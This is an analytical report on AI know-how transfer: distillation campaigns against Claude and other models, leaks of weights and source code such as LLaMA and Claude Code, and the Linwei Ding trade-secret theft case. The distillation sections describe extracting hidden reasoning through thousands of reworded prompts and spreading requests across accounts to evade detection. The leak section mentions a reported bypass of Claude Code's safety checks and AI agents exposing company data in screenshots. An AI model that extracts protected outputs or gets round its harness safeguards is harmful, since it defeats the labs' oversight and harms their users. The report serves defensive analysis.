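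Distillation makes reinforcement learning easier to start, because GRPO needs at least one success among a model's attempts at a question. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If a few thousand worked examples raise the success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 56%, and reinforcement learning can then produce most of the remaining improvement.

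A strong base model can manage without this head start, as DeepSeek showed when it trained R1-Zero without any worked examples. The evidence is imperfect because the pretraining text for V3, R1-Zero's base model, included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged this but said it had not added such text on purpose.

Reinforcement learning also needs varied tasks, graders that the model can't exploit, and software that can run huge numbers of attempts at once. A rival's answers supply none of these directly. If a lab loses access to the rival's model, its progress slows somewhat if it has already built them, but may stop if it relied only on the answers.

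### What the labs and agencies allege

Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. In the same month, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

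Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched some Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of that traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is quite good evidence of who sent the requests, and the quick switch suggests that MiniMax wanted to train on outputs from the newest model.

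In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means all of May, June and July.

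| Lab | Exchanges alleged in September | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
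| SenseTime | No count; allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors | | |
| MiniMax | No count; allegedly ran a reselling service through a shell company | | |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the total in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. Either its traffic grew very quickly or Anthropic later traced more of it to the company.

Not every exchange with a rival's model becomes a training example. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days in June, most of them for cleaning up answers Zhipu had already collected. Only 770,609 passed through the system that prepared Claude's reasoning for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their own. They reportedly saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but others may only have been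 used to answer customers. Such forwarding also exposed the customers' private data, and it could mislead anyone testing a Chinese model online, because they might partly be testing Claude.

Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used the transcripts in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Traffic records can show what a lab collected, but establishing what went into a finished model requires other evidence, such as the lab's internal documents or code. Some labs did expose parts of their training work by using Claude to help with it. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how people explain their progress.

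On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

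In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). But on 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of doing so on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### The replies

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded and said the country's progress came from its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). After the June letter, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He told the state-run *Global Times* that distillation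 is common across the industry, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Distillation is indeed common, but that doesn't answer the allegation of fake accounts.

In July, a White House adviser said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Other critics objected that a model's outputs are not copyrighted, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

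Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. They don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on those answers, which can take just a few days. Moonshot may also have had more time with Fable than Xian implied. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June, under US export controls, and restored them on 1 July. If Fable 5 was one of them, it was already available before 12 June, and 1 July was the date it returned.

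### Checking the advisory's dates

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed.

| Alleged teacher | Public release | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
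| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini; April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Unclear |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

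The agencies may have meant later models in the same families. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 that August and V3.2 in December. But the agencies date R1 to early 2025 in the advisory, and three of the listed teacher models came out after that period. They also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, so only the two or three oldest models on the list could be relevant to it.

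The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for the M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out.

The claims about Moonshot are more consistent with the models' release dates. GPT-4o was more than a year old when Kimi K2 appeared in July 2025. However, the advisory says that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic reported that the requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus, an older Claude line. It also said that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only such attempt it described was Zhipu's. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish. The Moonshot list also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a licence that lets other developers build on it.

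These errors make the advisory a poor guide to which models were trained on which rivals' outputs. They don't show that the campaigns never happened, since Anthropic's evidence is separate and much more detailed.

### Is distillation the core of their strategy?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The companies have clearly put a lot of effort into distillation, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved.

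Toner told senators in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that several other factors were "at least as important" to their ability to follow American labs quickly. She pointed to the companies' own innovation and to other ways of getting secrets, such as hiring and hacking. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main factor, though public information wasn't enough to determine how much it contributed. Her testimony came before Anthropic's much larger September counts, which strengthen the case that the Chinese companies find distillation valuable.

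The way labs build models supports Toner's view. Distilled text mostly helps after pretraining, when a model learns to follow instructions and begins to reason. A lab still needs its own base model, chips, software and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek has published original work on several of these. If distillation were enough, any company with a few thousand accounts could have built a model like Kimi K3.

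Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to rival models would temporarily set back some Chinese labs. Independent labs would suffer more than large technology companies, which have other sources of data. The labs could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American labs pay their own contractors, though this would be slower and more expensive. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

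The companies probably differ in how much they rely on distillation. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model may indicate heavy reliance, whereas R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek can do without worked examples. The evidence supports the claim that distillation saves several of these labs substantial time and money in post-training, but not that it is the core of all six labs' work.

For catastrophic risk, the share matters less than whether distillation brings a dangerous capability within reach. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects, but it did not say how large the effect was. The finding is plausible because better general reasoning helps a model use dangerous knowledge it picked up in pretraining. The teacher's safeguards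 don't carry over, so the student's developer has to build its own and may choose not to.

### What can restrict it

A lab can't sell answers without letting customers read them, so every restriction on distillation also affects people who use the model honestly.

To detect distillation, labs look for groups of accounts that send similar requests, share payment details or work to the same timetable. Anthropic found one reselling network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned the first group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. The number of requests per account may not reveal a careful distiller. For example, the 800,000 examples used to train the small R1 models would come to only 160 per account if spread over 5,000 accounts.

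A stricter detector flags more honest customers. If 1,000 of a lab's million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so only about one flag in twelve is right. Toner warned that many defences would create barriers to normal use. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because people often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. It also requires some suspected users to verify their identity, which is a small nuisance for most people but a serious problem for a dissident who needs to stay anonymous.

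**Hiding the reasoning.** A model's full reasoning is especially useful for training other models, so several labs show customers only a summary. This makes each answer less useful for training without blocking anyone, but people can sometimes still extract the full reasoning. One lab tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests to get Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since limited how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which also restricts developers who have legitimate reasons to edit them.

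When a lab hides its model's full reasoning, customers lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. Outside safety researchers lose more, because they search that reasoning for signs of deception. The lab can give approved researchers access, but then it decides who gets to check its model.

**Altering answers.** The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that labs subtly change their responses to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This is the most worrying of the measures. A customer whose account is blocked knows it and can appeal, but one who gets a degraded answer may unknowingly use it in a medical report or a piece of software. In the example above, nearly 10,000 honest customers would get degraded answers. Safety evaluators, like distillers, send large numbers of similar questions, so they could be testing a weakened model without knowing it. The agencies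 also note that sophisticated distillers check the quality of the answers they receive. These distillers may therefore be more likely than honest customers to notice the changes.

**Sharing information.** A reselling network often serves several companies and draws on several labs' models. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts used by Alibaba. If one lab identifies such a network, it can warn the others. Toner favours this approach because the same information helps against hackers and fraudsters, but labs may share details about their customers, and a mistake by one lab could lead all of them to cut off an innocent company.

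A lab can offer its best model only to selected customers. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Restricting access is the most effective way to protect a particular model from distillation, but it also has the biggest downside, because everyone else goes without the model, including many hospitals and software companies that could use it to strengthen their defences.

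Safeguards on one model may still fail to contain a capability, because a rival can turn to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. Anthropic later warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking, Ruberry reports. If Zhipu never had access to Mythos, it reached that level by distilling weaker models, through its own training, or both.

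Access to open models is even harder to cut off. Thinking Machines, an American lab, pretrained its Inkling model itself but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, some of Claude's ability may have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines sending Claude a request. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teachers. Users can run these models on their own computers, where no lab can count the requests, hide the reasoning or close an account.

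## Leaks of weights, code and internal documents

A leak is disclosure without the owner's consent, either by someone with legitimate access or through the owner's mistake. Weights, code and internal documents can all leak in these ways. A follower that obtains a rival's weights can run the model itself, whereas one that distils the model needs a steady supply of its answers.

A leak differs from a release, in which the owner chooses to share, and from theft, in which an intruder breaks in or an employee secretly copies files for a rival. A leaked file is also complete, unlike gossip, which passes on only what somebody remembers. Leaks tend to be public. Anyone can use a file posted online, and the owner usually hears about it within hours, whereas theft may help a single follower without the victim ever finding out.

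### How LLaMA spread

The best-known leak of weights was that of LLaMA, a set of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial use.

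On 3 March somebody posted a download link for Meta's language model on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders also send pieces of the file to others, so no central server holds the only copy. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that an engineer compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and found that they matched. The files probably came from an approved user, but Meta would not discuss their origin. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy.

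In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (20 March 2023), Meta asked GitHub to remove a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 copies of the project. This made the weights harder to find but did not affect the copies on people's own computers. According to Vaughan-Nichols's *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (2023), Meta also sent notices to Hugging Face and eventually gave up.

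On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg at Meta (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

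Arithmetic supports the senators on this point. If Meta had sent the weights to 1,000 people, each would have needed to have less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing them on to keep the chance of a leak below 10%. An application form can't establish that anyone is that trustworthy.

### What people could do with the weights

LLaMA's users avoided most of the cost of training. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the largest version took about 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This is well above Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model. Training it on A100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would take about 1.2 million chip-hours and cost $2.4 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

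Running the model is much cheaper, although the weights must fit in memory. Users can shrink the weights through quantization, which stores each one less precisely and usually makes the model slightly less accurate.

| Version | Memory at two bytes per weight | Memory at half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
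| 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |

The engineer who checked the leaked files had a workstation with 96 GB of memory on its AI chips. It could hold the 33-billion-parameter version at two bytes per weight, but the largest version fit only after quantization. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version, which runs on a single A100, beat GPT-3 on many tests.

LLaMA was a base model, but Stanford researchers turned its smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca by distilling an OpenAI model. An encyclopedia article on iiab.live describes Alpaca as comparable in ability to the OpenAI model, at modest cost. Stanford soon took the public demo offline, partly because Alpaca gave false answers.

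Other developers could fine-tune the leaked weights cheaply with LoRA, a method that Microsoft researchers had published in 2021. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In the 13-billion version, a typical *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, training adjusts only about 82,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the total. This saves enough memory that a hobbyist could adapt a model that only a large company could have trained.

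### What the leak changed

The leak revealed little about how Meta had built LLaMA, because Meta had already published a paper on it. Most developers lacked the compute and engineers to train such a model from the paper, but with the leaked weights they did not need to.

Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. If it would have done so without the leak, the leak gave the public a strong model about four and a half months early. Some work built on LLaMA didn't need the leak, since Stanford had permission to use the weights, as VentureBeat reported in *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*. The leak let developers without permission repeat and extend such work.

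The leak would matter much more if it also led Meta to release Llama 2 openly. Vaughan-Nichols thinks Meta embraced open release after it failed to get the files taken down. This is possible, but Meta also had commercial reasons. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's success. Without access to Meta's internal discussions, it is hard to tell how much the leak influenced the decision.

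The known harm was small. The senators mentioned people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder, and found that LLaMA would write a scam message that ChatGPT refused to. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers quoted by The Verge, said at the time that they knew of no documented malicious use of such models. But LLaMA was too weak to do much damage. Four and a half months of early access to a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be far more dangerous, and the developer could not later revoke it.

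### Miqu and exposed access keys

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had made Miqu by training Llama 2 further. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most early user tests and came second to GPT-4 on one test.

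A competitor could run or fine-tune Miqu, and could learn from Mensch's statement that Mistral had built on Meta's model for its first customers, but not what data Mistral had added. Hobbyists tested the model immediately, but a rival lab had little reason to build on a file it had no right to use when Llama 2 was freely available. Mistral had put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in the leaked copy, which can help trace a leak to a customer. That may deter other leaks, but it doesn't stop people from running the model.

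Weights are also at risk when a company accidentally publishes the keys to its storage. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Wiz searched GitHub for such keys and found that many leading AI companies had exposed some. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that one key, left in a deleted copy of a project, gave access to about a thousand private models. Someone could have used the key to take the models, but its exposure isn't evidence that anyone did.

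### The Claude Code source

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code is a harness, the software that gives a model tools, controls which commands it can run and selects the text it sees. The model itself stays on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code by leaving a source map in version 2.1.88. Companies usually scramble a program's source code before distributing it, and a source map lets their own engineers read it again. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and announced it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). It exposed about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data or credentials were exposed, according to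 Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) reports that the code contained an unreleased mode for running in the background, a five-stage system for managing the text the model has in view, and defences against distillation. A follower that knows how such a defence works can look for a way around it. The code did not include Claude's weights, its training data or the methods Anthropic used to train it.

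VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) calls the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". That seems too strong, because customers already had the scrambled program on their computers and a determined rival could have worked out much of its design from that. The leak saved rivals that effort, and was probably most useful to small developers who wanted to build a similar product around an open model.

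Some developers used the leaked code. Botmonster Tech reports that a rewrite in the programming languages Python and Rust became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, and calls it a "clean-room" rewrite. That term normally means the programmers have never seen the original, which is doubtful here because the project followed directly from the leak. There is no public evidence that another frontier lab used the code.

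pete-builds (2026), a personal web page that tracked the leak, reports that the security company Adversa AI found a way to bypass Claude Code's safety checks, involving a limit of 50 subcommands. Attackers could exploit the flaw until Anthropic learned of it and could fix it. Criminals also used the publicity to spread malware.

### Memos and drafts

Leaked plans can show where a company is heading, but they can also mislead. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a memo in which a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over open-source developers. The researcher described how quickly hobbyists had improved LLaMA after its weights leaked, and argued that Google was paying too little attention to LoRA.

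A competitor could learn from the memo that at least one Google researcher considered cheap fine-tuning a serious threat. Its technical ideas were already public, and the memo was one employee's opinion, not company policy. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, later said he disagreed with it. Google went on to build much larger closed models, so a rival would have been wrong to treat the memo as Google's plan.

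In March 2026, days before the Claude Code leak, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including draft material about an unreleased model called Mythos (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code source code leaked through npm registry misconfiguration* reports that Anthropic attributed this to human error in setting up its web content management system. Rivals learned early that Mythos existed, but draft announcements mostly contain what a company intends to publish anyway, so they give rivals a little time rather than lasting secrets. No rival is publicly known to have changed its plans because of the draft.

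AI agents are a newer source of leaks. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* that agents had exposed tech companies' data in screenshots. A lab that gives thousands of agents access to its internal documents creates many more opportunities for this kind of mistake, even if it hires nobody new.

### Why recalling a leak fails

A lab can ask websites to remove leaked files, but one surviving copy is enough for the files to spread again. Suppose 403 people each have a copy, and the lab has a 99% chance of getting any one of them deleted. The chance of getting every copy deleted is about 2% (0.99<sup>403</sup>). Developers had copied Claude Code's leaked source code more than 40,000 times on GitHub before Anthropic removed it, according to *Inside Claude Code*. pete-builds reports that Anthropic sent more than 8,000 takedown requests,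 and that developers translated the code into other languages to avoid them.

Copyright generally protects the wording of a program, not the ideas in it, so a sufficiently independent rewrite can be lawful. Takedown notices also depend on the company having a valid copyright claim. Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA while arguing elsewhere against copyright restrictions on AI, according to a *Business Insider* report summarised in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*.

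Prevention is therefore much more useful than takedown. If Meta had let researchers use LLaMA only on its own servers, they would have had no file to leak. But they would also have had less freedom to inspect and modify the model, and allowing that was a main reason for sharing it. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would reduce trust between companies and academics and make companies less willing to share.

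Accidental leaks are easier to prevent. A lab can have a program scan every release for source maps and access keys, and block any release that contains them. This would probably have stopped the Claude Code leak, and it doesn't burden honest users. According to BeyondMachines, a similar exposure in February 2025 had already given Anthropic warning. Keeping a company small does not reliably prevent leaks. Wiz found exposed secrets at a company with only 14 listed members on GitHub, but none at one with 28 members and 60 public projects.

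### Leaks that warn the public

Some people leak because they think outsiders need to know about a danger. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Riley, the company described a pattern of misconduct and said the researchers had broken "the trust essential to our work". Neither the researchers nor the organisation has been publicly named. OpenAI has not said what kind of information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether they were warning about a risk, revealing a valuable method, or both.

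In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he had lost his job for sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

An employee can usually warn that a model is dangerous without disclosing the information that would most help developers trying to catch up. The employee may need to disclose test results, incident reports or a decision to ignore them, but rarely weights, source code or training settings. Sometimes, though, the evidence for a warning also helps those developers. A report that a model can design a dangerous virus shows them that such a model can be built, and outsiders may not believe the report without technical details.

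An employee can limit this harm by telling a regulator or an evaluator in confidence instead of posting documents online. This works only if the recipient can keep the information secret and has the power to act, and if the employee can report without being punished. Otherwise, a public leak may be the only warning anyone gets.

OpenAI's safety teams see internal research that the company says requires deep trust. If labs respond to leaks by showing their safety teams less, they will protect some know-how, but those teams will be less likely to find dangers.

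## Theft by insiders and intruders

Theft of know-how means secretly taking a developer's confidential information to use it or pass it on. The thief may be an insider, who has legitimate access, or an intruder, who breaks in.

American law distinguishes theft of trade secrets from economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets is a commercial crime, and the thief may only want to help a rival company or start one. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for it. The maximum sentence per count is 10 years for theft and 15 for espionage. Copying the same files can be either crime, as the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, showed.

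### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that lets large numbers of AI chips run efficiently together. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. Those 105 documents came to 2,425 pages, according to The Wire China, which is why most accounts mention "more than 2,000 pages".

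The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories, which cover three kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | What the documents covered | Who could best use them |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself | The chip's internal specifications, the machines built around it, and the software that manages them | A company that can design chips and have them made |
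| GPUs, the AI chips Google buys | Google's custom machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together | Any developer with a lot of GPUs |
| SmartNICs, Google's custom network cards | A chip component that moves data quickly between machines, and its software | A company that builds its own networking hardware |

The files described the computer on which Google trains its models, rather than the training itself. Their categories include no model weights, training data or reinforcement-learning recipes. They could still be valuable to a follower that has many chips but little experience running them together.

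Prosecutors said the files would let Ding skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer and undercut a decade of Google's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

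Novak's view fits what Collins found about lasers. Nobody Collins interviewed had built one from written sources alone. But Ding had also worked on Google's system, so he could have filled some gaps in the files from memory. The Wire China reports that one Chinese company that interviewed him worried that people used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt elsewhere. A Chinese investment firm turned down his business plan, partly because it wanted more detail on how the technology would work. A large company with its own chips and engineers might have got more out of the same files.

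Ding's case shows that an employee could get a great deal of material out of Google, but nobody is known to have learned from it. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them.

In the summer of 2022 Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, for about $14,800 a month. That August its chairman asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library. Ding, who still worked for Google, replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. The law usually draws a similar line between changing employers and stealing, except that a trade secret can remain protected even if a former employee only remembers it.

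### How Google found out

Ding left Rongshu in the spring of 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. In November he presented the company in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, an investment firm that had agreed to fund Zhisuan in return for a 7% stake. In his slides, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a system of tens of thousands of chips, and proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's system.

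Google knew nothing of this in early December, when it noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. An investigator called him on video while he was in China, but Ding had arranged to look as though he was in his California office. He said he wasn't planning to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

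Ding resigned on 26 December. A few days later, someone outside Google told the company about his talk in Beijing. Google cut off his access, searched its records and found what he had taken. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Nineteen months had passed since the first upload. According to the Department of Justice, Google already logged file transfers, ran automated checks for suspicious behaviour, and limited the most sensitive files to staff who needed them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Both accounts could be true, because prosecutors called only 105 of the 1,255 documents trade secrets.

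The amount of activity at Google also made the uploads easy to miss. Witnesses from its security staff said one system recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. Even if a filter wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, investigators would have 60 false alarms to check every day. Google's records were much more useful once the company knew whom to look for.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

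In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The evidence of espionage came mainly from Ding's attempts to build his business. He had cited China's AI policies in presentations to investors. He had also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China develop computing infrastructure on a par with the international level. The state-owned Lingang Group had discussed investing 10 million yuan in Zhisuan, and his list of prospective customers included other state-owned companies.

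Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors did have to prove what Ding intended or knew when he stole the secrets. The uploads they presented to the jury as theft ended in the spring of 2023, but most of their evidence about the Chinese government dated from that autumn.

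Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the government. They also argued that his download of the files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. He also said that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft.

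In June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of espionage. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The evidence suggested only that Ding eventually wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

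The acquittal is a limited guide to the danger. If Ding had sold a working system to a state-owned company, the Chinese government might have gained as much as it would have from a spy. Chhabria had to decide what Ding intended when he copied the files, not who might eventually have used them. For the same reason, the case is poor evidence that China was directing thefts from American labs.

### The sentence and the sanctions

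On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000. In a purely commercial case in 2020, another judge gave a longer sentence, 18 months, to Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer who stole trade secrets from Google and became an executive at Uber (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*).

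On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's backers, naming Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment partnerships connected to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions did not depend on the espionage convictions, because the law covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used the law in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

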